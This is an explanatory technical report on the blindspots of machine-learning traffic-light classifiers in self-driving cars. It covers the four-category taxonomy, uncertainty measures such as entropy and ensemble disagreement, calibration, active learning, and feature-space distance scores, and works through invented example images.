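# Blindspots in machine-learning models: four categories and how each is detected in driving perception

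## What a blindspot is and the four categories

A blindspot in a trained machine-learning model is a weakness that ordinary testing has not revealed and that may make the model fail on certain inputs. Unless someone looks for it beforehand, users tend to discover it when the model gives a wrong output. Software that reads traffic lights for self-driving cars is a convenient place to study blindspots. The task is easy to describe (is the light red, amber or green?), and one wrong answer can send a car into a junction while other traffic is crossing it.

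In *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022) sorted the blindspots of driving-perception models into four categories. Model blindspots are inputs on which the model is highly uncertain of its answer. Data blindspots are regions that the training data do not cover. Human-identified blindspots are conceptual gaps that a person notices, and safety blindspots are inputs whose misclassification could endanger the vehicle. This is a position paper, and its planned experiment had not yet been run, so the categories are best read as a proposal about where to search for failures.

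In this report, a blindspot is a gap in the model that can make its output wrong even when, for example, a traffic light is sharp, well exposed and in the middle of the picture, so moving the camera does not help. Some research on self-driving cars uses the word more as drivers do, for an area hidden from view, such as the area around a vehicle that the mirrors do not show. *BlindSpotNet* (Fukuda, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to mark the stretches of road that parked cars, street corners and pedestrians hide from the camera. Its training data came from driving videos, and it counted as a blind spot any piece of road that is invisible in the current frame and comes into view within the next five seconds. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which documents an open-source driving system, similarly describes a blind spot as a place about which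 the sensors supply no information and from which something may jump out.

### From camera image to driving decision

Rajendran and colleagues have in mind a modular driving system, one that engineers build from separate parts with separate jobs. The perception component turns sensor data into objects, labels and positions; in the terms of Autoware's *Perception component design*, it adds semantic information to what the sensors, the map and the vehicle's position estimate supply. The planner then decides how the vehicle moves, given what perception reports. (There are also end-to-end systems, in which one large model does nearly everything. Rajendran and colleagues set these aside because they see no feasible way to certify the safety of something so opaque.)

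To read a traffic light, Autoware first looks up the lights that the map records along the vehicle's route and projects them into the camera image, which gives a rough rectangle where each light should appear. A neural network finds the light's exact position inside that rectangle. A second network, the classifier, receives the cropped patch and outputs a colour and the direction of any arrow. Another program uses laser measurements to mark lights hidden from the camera. The software then merges the results from its cameras, adds any signal states received by radio, and sends the result to the planner.

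According to an older edition of Autoware's documentation, its traffic-light planning module finds the light on the route and its stop line in the map, takes the recognition result with the highest reliability, and applies rules to decide whether to stop or go. The same documentation states that rule-based planning depends greatly on accurate perception. If the perception system classifies a red light as green, the planning module applies the rules for a green light.

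The classifier is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. The image enters as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per label, and a final step converts these into probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.85 for red, 0.05 for amber and 0.10 for green. The model outputs the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The confidence comes from the same arithmetic as the label, and a confidence of 0.85 does not guarantee that 85 out of 100 such images are classified correctly.

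Engineers call the numbers inside the network features. A single feature need not correspond to anything a person could name. If a layer has 500 neurons, each of which outputs one number, the layer turns every image into a list of 500 features, or equivalently a point in a 500-dimensional feature space. Images that the network processes in similar ways land close together in this space, so engineers can check whether a new image lies near anything in the training data. Rajendran and colleagues take their features from a fully connected layer late in the network, meaning a layer in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before.

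Recognising traffic lights also involves more than telling three colours apart. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into finding the lights, classifying their state and classifying their pictograms, such as arrows. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds relevance, which means determining which light applies to the vehicle. It lists relevance among the open challenges, along with distant lights, bad illumination, and rare arrow and flashing states.

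Relevance recurs in what follows, and *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A system can detect a traffic light and name its colour correctly without establishing whether that light governs going straight, turning left, turning right or making a U-turn. Zou and colleagues therefore trained models to output a colour and a verdict of stop or go for each of the four manoeuvres from a single front-view image. They separately counted false gos, which permit a manoeuvre that the signal forbids, and false stops, which forbid one that it permits. ResNet-18, a standard image network, gave the right verdict for about 90% of the manoeuvres, but it answered "go" for 32% of those that should have been "stop". Its false-stop rate was only 3%. These rates imply that "stop" was correct for only about a quarter of the manoeuvres, so a high error rate on them lowers overall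 accuracy much less. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the system would let a car through a red light. The model that Zou and colleagues designed for the task cut false gos to 14%.

### Training sets and active learning

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of images with correct labels, usually attached by people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers inside the network until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Engineers hold back some labelled images from training and test the finished model on them.

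Autoware reports training its classifier of vehicle signals on 58,600 images and testing it on another 10,000, all of Japanese traffic lights. Two versions of the network reached 99.76% and 99.81% on the test, or about 24 and 19 mistakes in 10,000 images. That is impressive for Japanese lights, but the test doesn't measure accuracy on any others, because its images came from the same stock as the training images. Pavlitska and colleagues note that signal devices look different from country to country. The size of a dataset can also mislead. LaRa, one of the first public collections, holds over 11,000 images, all from a single drive of about nine minutes through Paris. Consecutive video frames look much alike, so these images show far less variety than 11,000 separate scenes would. The DriveU dataset, by contrast, draws on eleven German cities.

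How much the training data must cover depends on the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its driving system is supposed to work. For example, a lack of night images in the training set is a problem for a car that will drive at night, but not for a shuttle that runs only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m.

The time people need for labelling limits how many more images engineers can add to a training set. A fleet of cars can record millions of hours of driving, too much for people to label in full. The usual compromise is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. In the version that Rajendran and colleagues adopt, engineers train a first model on a small labelled set and divide the large unlabelled pool into chunks. The algorithm scores every image in the first chunk and sends the highest-scoring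 few per cent to human annotators. The engineers then retrain the model with the new labels and repeat the process with the next chunk.

The choice of images then depends on the score. According to *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), most algorithms rely on uncertainty, which favours images with the least certain predictions, or on diversity, which favours images that together cover the data space with little repetition. Rajendran and colleagues considered these two scores insufficient for safety and added two based on human judgement, one for how ambiguous an image appears to the annotator and one for how much harm a mistake on it could do. Each of their four categories of blindspot corresponds to one of these four scores. Each category is in effect a reason for showing an image to a person, which explains much of the definitions' wording.

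### The four definitions

Rajendran and colleagues (2022) broadly describe blindspots as deficiencies in a model that may harm its performance and its adaptability to unknown and uncertain situations. They cite *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). Like *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), it studied agents trained in simulation that make costly errors in the real world because the simulator left something out, such as ambulances. That earlier work included error in the definition of a blindspot, whereas the 2022 definition requires only that a deficiency *may* do harm, and this looser wording carries over into the categories.

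A **model blindspot** is the set of data points on which the model is highly uncertain about its predicted label, together with the regions of feature space that these points enclose. Rajendran and colleagues identify such points by their high predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible labels. For example, an image that gets nearly equal probabilities for red and green is part of a blindspot, whatever the reason.

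The paper defines **data blindspots** as "the areas of the feature space that are not covered in the training set". For example, if a training set contains only daytime images, a night image would lie very far from everything in it. The paper warns that one cannot fully trust the model's output for the night image, even if that output has low entropy. A model can give a confident answer in a region where it has no training examples, so the probabilities alone will not reveal this kind of gap.

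**Human-identified blindspots** involve "more conceptual aspects" that a dataset may contain and that neither uncertainty nor coverage captures. The paper's example is an image with two visible traffic lights, one for traffic turning left and one for traffic going straight. The image need not be rare or blurred. The ego vehicle (the car carrying the camera) is in the rightmost lane. A person can work out that a car in that lane could not turn left, so only the light for traffic going straight applies. This requires knowledge about lanes and turns that a black-box model does not necessarily have.

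A **safety blindspot** is a data point whose misclassification by the specific trained model, a component of a larger system, could compromise that system's safety. The paper later notes that the consequences of misclassifying a traffic light depend on which colour the model mistakes for which, and on what else is in the scene, such as a pedestrian crossing or an intersection. A clear example is mistaking red for green when pedestrians are in front of the car.

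Only this last definition, the safety one, uses the word "misclassification". An image can therefore lie in a blindspot and still be labelled correctly. In a model blindspot, the probabilities are almost evenly split, but the model may still choose the right label. In a data blindspot, the model may do perfectly well without any relevant training. The two-light image counts as a human-identified blindspot because it is "potentially difficult to classify", which doesn't rule out a correct answer. The safety definition concerns what a misclassification would lead to, so an image can satisfy it before any misclassification has occurred. A count of blindspots under these definitions is a count of places where failure is plausible or would be serious, so it will not equal the number of failures.

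### Four invented images

The numerical examples from here on use four invented images and an imaginary classifier, whose probabilities are also invented. The classifier takes a whole camera frame and assigns probabilities to red, amber and green as the state of the traffic light that applies to the car. Its training set contains only daytime images.

| Image | Scene | True state | Red | Amber | Green | Output |
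|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun glare on the light | Red | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Red, correct |
| 2 | Night | Green | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Green, correct |
| 3 | Two lights for different lanes; the relevant one is green | Green | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Red, wrong |
| 4 | Clear daytime view of a light at a pedestrian crossing | Red | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | Green, wrong |

Image 1 is the model blindspot. The imaginary classifier correctly chooses red, but with a confidence of 0.40, only 0.05 higher than for green, and a slightly different angle of the sun might have reversed the order. Engineers sometimes handle this kind of weakness with a rule outside the network, which this classifier lacks. Autoware, for instance, sets the colour to "unknown" and the confidence to zero for any patch it judges to be backlit.

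Image 2 shows a data blindspot. The classifier was trained on no night images, yet it labels this one correctly with a confidence of 0.97, the highest of the four. This may be because a green lamp looks similar enough at night and by day. The classifier could be just as confident in a wrong label for the next night image, such as one with a row of red tail lights under the signal, and the two cases could not be told apart from its output.

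In Image 3, which follows the example in the 2022 paper, the car is in the right-hand lane, the light for left-turning traffic is red and the light for traffic going straight on is green. The classifier reports red with a confidence of 0.93, which is the colour of the left-turn light, not the one that applies to the car. This causes a false stop, in which the car halts at a green signal. How much trouble such an image causes depends on the rest of the system. A pipeline like Autoware's, which uses the map and the route to decide where in the picture to look, may narrow the choice of lights before the classifier runs, but a classifier that receives only the whole frame lacks that information.

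Image 4 is the safety blindspot. It was taken in clear light at an ordinary hour, with only one signal in view. The classifier assigns 0.90 to green and 0.06 to red, the true state. This is a false go at a place where people may be stepping off the kerb. A rule that sends every output with a confidence below 0.5 to review would hold back Image 1, which is correct, and pass Image 4 to the planner.

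## Model blindspots, found by measuring uncertainty

Model blindspots are the easiest of the four kinds to search for. A simple calculation converts the classifier's probabilities into an uncertainty score. It doesn't require the correct label, so engineers can run it on any amount of unlabelled data, and a car can run it on every frame as it drives.

The images with high scores are also, in theory, the ones most worth labelling. The classifier outputs red in one region of feature space, amber in another and green in a third, and the borders between these regions are its decision boundaries. On the border between red and green, the two probabilities are equal and a tiny change to the image can flip the output. Rajendran and colleagues describe uncertainty sampling as a search for unlabelled items near a decision boundary. Labelling such an image shows which side of the border it belongs on,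 and retraining can move the border to fit. Labelling an image deep inside the red region usually just confirms the classifier's output, so the annotator's work adds very little.

### Predictive entropy

The usual score is predictive entropy. If a classifier gives $c$ labels the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_c$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln c$, when all the labels are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum is 0.69 nats for two labels and 1.10 for three. Dividing $H$ by $\ln c$ gives a value from zero to one for every classifier.

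For Image 1, the invented picture with sun glare, red contributes 0.367 nats, amber 0.347 and green 0.367. These add up to 1.08, and dividing by 1.10 gives 0.98.

| Image | Red / amber / green | Entropy (nats) | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sun glare | 0.40 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 2, night | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3, two lights | 0.93 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
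| 4, pedestrian crossing | 0.06 / 0.04 / 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

A labelling algorithm that could select only one image would pick Image 1 by a wide margin. Images 3 and 4, the two that the classifier gets wrong, score far lower.

With more than two labels, entropy is only a rough guide to how close an image is to the nearest decision boundary. An image with probabilities of 0.50 for red, 0.50 for green and zero for amber is on the border between red and green, and its scaled entropy is 0.63. An image with probabilities of 0.50 for red and 0.25 each for green and amber is well inside the red region, yet its scaled entropy is 0.95. An even split between stop and go is probably more worrying for a car approaching a junction.

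The formula printed in the 2022 paper has a stray $p_i$ in front of the sum. Outside the sum, $p_i$ doesn't refer to any particular label, so the formula as printed has no definite value. The surrounding text makes it fairly clear that Rajendran and colleagues mean ordinary entropy. They also write that an entropy of one means maximum doubt, but for three labels this is true only after dividing by $\ln 3$. Without that division, Image 1 scores above one.

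### Noisy images and missing knowledge

Entropy can be high for two reasons, which the entropy value alone does not distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. If glare has washed out the colour of the lamp, more training data will not recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) associates it with data that the training set under-represents.

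Labelling more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If a person can still see the red lamp in Image 1 and the training set held very few pictures with glare, labelling more of them would probably help. But if even a person can't read the lamp, the annotator can only guess, and the label may do more harm than good. The entropy is 0.98 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

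To separate the two kinds, engineers need several sets of probabilities for the same image. They can get these from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The entropy of the members' average prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies measures the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves the disagreement between members, also called mutual information, which serves as the estimate of the epistemic part:

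$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of the members' } H$$

Two small ensembles, each with two members and only the labels red and green, show how this works.

| | Member A (red/green) | Member B (red/green) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members contradict each other | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
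| Members are equally unsure | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

(Before rounding, the first row is 0.693 minus 0.325, or 0.368.) The average prediction is 0.5 for each label in both rows, so total entropy cannot distinguish them. In the first row, each member makes a fairly definite prediction, but the predictions conflict. The training data evidently did not determine which colour is correct, but a label could. In the second row, the members all predict that the image could be either colour.

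In their 2022 paper, Rajendran and colleagues plan to use an ensemble to generate the "average predictive entropy", which could mean two things. If they mean the average of the members' entropies, the contradictory pair scores 0.33 and the unsure pair 0.69, so the algorithm would send annotators the unsure pair's image, where a label is likely to help less. If they mean the entropy of the members' average prediction, the two images tie. Only the difference between the two, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, ranks the contradictory pair first.

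The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is an estimate, and its quality depends on how much the ensemble's members vary. Models trained on the same daytime pictures may agree about a night picture even though their training gives no basis for it. Still, ensembles seem to be the best common tool for separating the two kinds. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, cites a 2022 comparison of four methods by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, which found that ensembles did this best overall.

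### Ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting values, so each copy ends up with somewhat different weights. The copies tend to give similar outputs where the training data determined the answer, and they can differ more elsewhere. The drawback is that an ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, and a car must store and run all five.

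Monte Carlo dropout requires storing only one network, rather than the several in an ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times with different neurons switched off each time, and treat the outputs like those of an ensemble. The car still has to run the network repeatedly, and the variants tend to make similar mistakes because they share most of their multipliers. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), which applies both methods to medical images, cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that deep ensembles generally do better because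 their members are less correlated.

Single-pass methods try to avoid this repetition. Chen and colleagues designed one called HyperDUM for systems that combine cameras with laser sensors. It condenses the features of the training data into prototypes, one for each type of condition such as rain or night, and scores a new input by how closely its features resemble them. Chen and colleagues counted the main arithmetic operations in the uncertainty calculation on one driving dataset and found 112 million for HyperDUM, compared with 991 million for each of two ten-pass methods. HyperDUM needs labels for the driving conditions. It measures how similar an input is to the training data, which is close to the coverage that defines data blindspots.

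How much delay an ensemble adds depends on how engineers build it. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed several designs for a detector that finds road users in camera images. They measured only the decoder, the later part of the network that turns image features into detected objects. The plain decoder took 10.7 milliseconds per image. An ensemble of five decoders, run one after another to save memory, took 53.4 milliseconds. This is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Monte Carlo dropout took only 18.4 milliseconds because its five variants ran side by side.

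Their own method, GroupEnsemble, also took 18.4 milliseconds. The detector uses learned lists of numbers, called queries, to locate objects, and training produces five separate groups of them. Engineers normally discard four groups after training, but GroupEnsemble keeps all five and compares the objects that each group finds. This adds less than 1% to the size of the network. The ensemble more than doubled the network's size, from 43 to 89 million parameters, even though its members shared the part that extracts features from the image. Five complete networks would have needed about 216 million. All the timings come from a workstation graphics card, and a vehicle's computer may well be slower.

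### When the model must also find the object

A real system must find a traffic light before it can classify its colour, and this adds two kinds of uncertainty that the entropy of the colour prediction does not capture.

The first concerns position. A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label with a confidence, but high confidence in "traffic light" does not mean that the box is in the right place. A box that sits slightly too low could cut the red lamp out of the patch passed to the colour classifier. When an ensemble or another method produces several sets of boxes, software can group the overlapping boxes that have the same label and use the spread of their edges to estimate how uncertain the position is. Yang and colleagues scored their methods on how accurate the detections were and how well the methods estimated uncertainty in both label and position. On Cityscapes,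 a dataset of urban street scenes, the plain detector scored 9.4, dropout 18.9 and the ensemble 19.3. A combination of dropout and GroupEnsemble scored highest, at 21.4.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from the same standard methods. The researchers tested an ensemble of six members and dropout with six passes on nuScenes, a driving dataset in which detectors place objects in three dimensions. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. For the camera-based detector, the ensemble lowered the score from 38.3 to 33.2, and dropout lowered it to 36.9. Neither method made the confidences more trustworthy. The researchers attribute the poor results to the grouping step, which merged neighbouring objects into one because the scenes contain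 many small objects close together, such as traffic cones. Traffic lights often hang in pairs or rows, so I expect a similar risk for them.

Uncertainty is harder to measure for a missed object, because a detector that draws no box gives no probabilities from which to calculate an entropy. If only some members of an ensemble find a traffic light, their boxes still provide evidence of the disagreement. GroupEnsemble, for example, multiplies the confidence by the share of groups that found the object, so a light that two out of five groups detect keeps only 40% of its highest score. If every member misses the light, there is no score to reduce, but a system like Autoware, which looks up the expected lights in a map, can still register that a box is missing.

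### Choosing images by disagreement

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested the idea on an industrial scale at the chipmaker Nvidia. Their detector covered cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights. They scored each image by the highest disagreement anywhere on the detector's internal probability map, which holds a value for each class in each patch of the image. A faint response could therefore raise the score even where the detector would have drawn no box.

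The researchers trained six models on 100,000 random images and used them to score the rest of the 847,000-image collection. For each selection rule they tested, they then added 200,000 images chosen by that rule to the training set and trained a new model. The precision in the table is average precision, weighted across object sizes.

| How the 200,000 images were chosen | Precision | Labelled boxes (millions) |
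|---|---|---|
| Highest disagreement in the ensemble | 75.3 | 4.8 |
| Highest entropy | 75.2 | 5.3 |
| At random | 73.4 | 3.7 |
| Highest disagreement between dropout passes | 72.0 | 3.1 |
| Lowest disagreement in the ensemble | 68.0 | not given |

The seven-point gap between choosing the images with the most disagreement and those with the least is good evidence that uncertainty picks out useful images. The gain over random choice is only about two points, and some of it may come from extra labelling, because the images with the most disagreement contained 29% more boxes than the random ones. Dropout did worse than random choice, though its images also contained the fewest boxes. Plain entropy did almost as well as disagreement, which suggests that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty made little difference in this test, except to the number of boxes to label.

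In another experiment, Haussmann and colleagues repeated the selection for three rounds. After the first, precision on traffic lights was 72.1 with selected images and 69.5 with random ones. By the third round, the training set held 700,000 images, so there was little left to choose from, and the advantage had nearly disappeared. Results were better when the algorithm could pick the same image more than once. That version used only 402,000 different images and scored 75.3 on traffic lights, against 71.6 for a model trained once on the whole collection, so repeating difficult images evidently helped more than adding easy ones.

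In their best-known experiment, they tried to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night, which the existing training set covered poorly. From a pool of two million night images, an ensemble of eight models chose 19,000, and human experts chose another 19,000. The ensemble's images raised precision by 5.9% for bicycles and 3.3% for people, compared with 1.4% and 0.7% for the experts' images. The paper's text gives the last figure as 1.1%, but its table gives 0.7%. Labelling took about the same time for both sets.

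The algorithm selected some of the test images behind these figures, which favours a model trained on similar images. Haussmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on test images that only the experts had chosen. The algorithm kept a modest lead for bicycles, 3.2% against 2.3%, and the two were nearly equal for people, at 1.4% and 1.3%. This second test favours the experts for the same reason, so the true difference probably lies between the two results. The experts also tended to pick consecutive frames from the same video, which wasted part of their quota. I think the result shows that selecting images by disagreement can match expert selection and sometimes beat it, at a scale where manual selection is slow. It does not support the fourfold advantage mentioned in the paper's conclusion.

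### Calibration

Only the order of the scores matters when choosing images. A planner that slows the car whenever confidence drops below 0.8 also needs the model to be calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 outputs to which a calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time often failed this test. On a standard set of small photographs, a 5-layer network from the 1990s had average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They traced this partly to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the training algorithm can still lower its error measure by pushing the probabilities closer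 to one.

The common measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the accuracy and the average confidence, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

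Suppose that 800 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 40% are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20. Weighting them by each group's share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. A low error does not make a model useful. If half of all lights were red, a model that always answered "red" with a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. For detectors, researchers replace accuracy with the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, so the error does not account for missed objects.

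The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They choose the temperature to fit a set of labelled images held back from training. A temperature above one makes the probabilities more even. With a temperature of 2, the confidence for Image 4 would fall from 0.90 to 0.68, and the output would still be green. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. The four invented images would also keep their order, from Image 1 with the lowest confidence to Image 2 with the highest. A more flexible repair, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function that maps each range of raw confidence to the success rate observed there.

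Both repairs rely on the car meeting the same mix of conditions as in the held-back images. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested how well a repair works when conditions differ. For their camera-based detector, isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class of object, cut the calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% in ordinary conditions. On artificially corrupted data, the same fitted repair cut the error from 13.0% to 7.4%, averaged over a range of disturbances and three levels of severity. The repair thus removed about 65% of the error in ordinary conditions but only 43% in corrupted ones, where the repaired detector was still nearly as badly calibrated as the unrepaired one had been in ordinary conditions.

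They tried to close this gap by lowering the confidence for objects whose features look unlike those of the training data. This made little difference on corrupted data, where the error fell from 7.4% to 7.2%. It worked better when they trained and calibrated the detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Ensembles may also stay better calibrated than single models. When Yang and colleagues added simulated fog to their street scenes, the plain detector's calibration error rose from 11.8% to 17.1%, while the ensemble's rose from 9.8% to 12.1%.

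### What a car can do with an uncertainty score

Even a good uncertainty score helps only if the rest of the system responds to it sensibly. Chen and colleagues used their scores to weaken the signal from unreliable sensors before combining camera and laser data. Overall, this raised average precision slightly, from 65.7 to 66.7. But for objects more than 75 metres away in rain, all five uncertainty methods they tested did worse than the plain detector, which scored 42.7. HyperDUM scored 40.5 and the dropout method 26.1. They suggest that distance and rain together probably made the system weaken the signals so much that too little remained for detection.

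Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested the decision-making side in a simulator. A program learned by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without hitting the braking cars ahead. Its input was a simplified overhead map of the road, from which the researchers sometimes deleted other vehicles. One version of the program received no warning of this, while another received an exact signal showing which vehicles might be missing, which is better information about its own perception than any real car could have.

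The version without a warning learned to drive defensively. It braked 70% of the time, kept an average of 38 metres from the car ahead and finished about 58% of its test drives under mixed disturbances. The version with the warning braked 57% of the time, kept 29 metres away and adjusted its distance when the signal changed. Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise this adaptation and the faster driving, but their abstract omits that this version finished only 33% of its drives. Its drives were also shorter on average, no doubt partly because a collision ends a drive early.

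The version that received the signal also collected about 16% less of the reward it was trained to maximise, so it wasn't simply making the trade of safety for speed that the reward encouraged. It could have matched the other version by ignoring the signal, so training probably hadn't found a good use for the extra information. Only one program was trained for each condition, and another training run might turn out differently.

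## Data blindspots, found by measuring coverage of the training set

Image 2, the night picture, has a scaled entropy of only 0.14, so an uncertainty score would not flag it. Engineers find data blindspots by comparing each new image with the training set, without using the model's output.

If all the training images show daylight, no label constrains what the network does at night. Two networks could fit the daytime images equally well and disagree about the night ones, and nothing in the training set would favour either. The classifier's correct answer for Image 2 is therefore weak evidence that it will classify the next night image correctly.

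High confidence doesn't show that the training set covered an input. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that networks tend to be overconfident even about objects they were not trained on, and cite a 2019 paper by Hein and colleagues that explains why. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Far from the training data, the raw scores of such a network change linearly and can keep growing. Suppose the only labels are red and green, and green's raw score is one point higher, which gives green a probability of 0.73. With features ten times as large, the lead could grow to ten points and the probability to 0.99995, although the image would be much less like anything in training.

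In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do give two examples of gaps in training data. A pedestrian detector may miss people wearing a type of clothing that doesn't appear in the data, and developers may leave out snow because it rarely falls where the vehicle drives. Engineers could find either gap before it caused an accident, and they would know what data to collect.

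### The distance score in the 2022 paper

Rajendran and colleagues measure coverage in a fully connected layer late in the network. Engineers first run every training image through the trained network and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each of the layer's $N$ features. The standard deviation measures how widely a feature usually varies around its mean. For a new image, they subtract the mean from each feature $f_i$ and divide by the standard deviation. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the feature lies above or below its mean. They then average the z-scores:

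$$Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Rajendran and colleagues intend a higher average to mean a more distant image, and the images with the highest averages go to the annotators. But in the printed formula, deviations in opposite directions cancel. If one feature is three standard deviations above its mean and another is three below, they average to zero, the same score as for an image that matches the training mean. An image with every feature three standard deviations below its mean scores −3, so the algorithm would rank it as more familiar than a typical training image.

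The repair is to remove the signs before averaging, either by taking absolute values or by squaring:

$$D_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{f_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right| \qquad D_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{f_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The pair +3 and −3 now scores 3 with absolute values and 9 with squares. The choice matters most when only a few features change. If the features follow bell curves, an ordinary training image scores about 0.8 with absolute values and about 1 with squares. Suppose something strange in a new image pushes 10 of 500 features 20 standard deviations from their means and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute score rises from 0.8 to only 1.2, and the squared score from 1 to 9.

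The formula also fails for a neuron that outputs zero for every training image, because it would divide by the neuron's standard deviation, which is zero. Dropping the neuron avoids the error but loses useful information, since a neuron responding for the first time is good evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

Suppose the repaired score with absolute values is 0.9 for Image 1 (glare), 4.2 for Image 2 (night), 0.8 for Image 3 (two lights) and 0.7 for Image 4 (pedestrian crossing), the four invented images. An algorithm that could send only one image to an annotator would choose Image 2, because its score is much higher than the rest. The other three score about the same as an ordinary daytime training image, and the lowest two are Images 3 and 4, which the classifier gets wrong.

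### Correlated features and gaps between clusters

The repaired score treats each feature separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose one feature rises with the brightness of the sky and another with the brightness of the road, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the daytime training images. In one new image, the sky and the road are both two standard deviations brighter than average. In another, the sky is two standard deviations brighter than average and the road is two standard deviations darker. Both images score 2, although daylight seldom produces the second combination.

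Mahalanobis distance separates them. It uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives less weight to deviations that usually occur together and more to those that don't. The image with a bright sky and a bright road now scores 2.1, and the one with a bright sky and a dark road scores 8.9.

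*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a version that does the calculation class by class and assumes that features follow a Gaussian distribution, which means treating each class as a single bell-shaped cloud in feature space. A traffic-light classifier would have one mean for red, one for amber and one for green, and the score would be the distance to the nearest mean. With 500 features, the covariance matrix has about 125,000 different entries, so engineers need plenty of training images to estimate it.

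Real training data may form several clusters with gaps between them. Suppose that half the images of green lights come from midday, where some feature lies between −1 and 1, and half come from night, where it lies between 9 and 11. The mean is 5, so a dusk image with a value of 5 has a z-score and a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training image has a value near 5.

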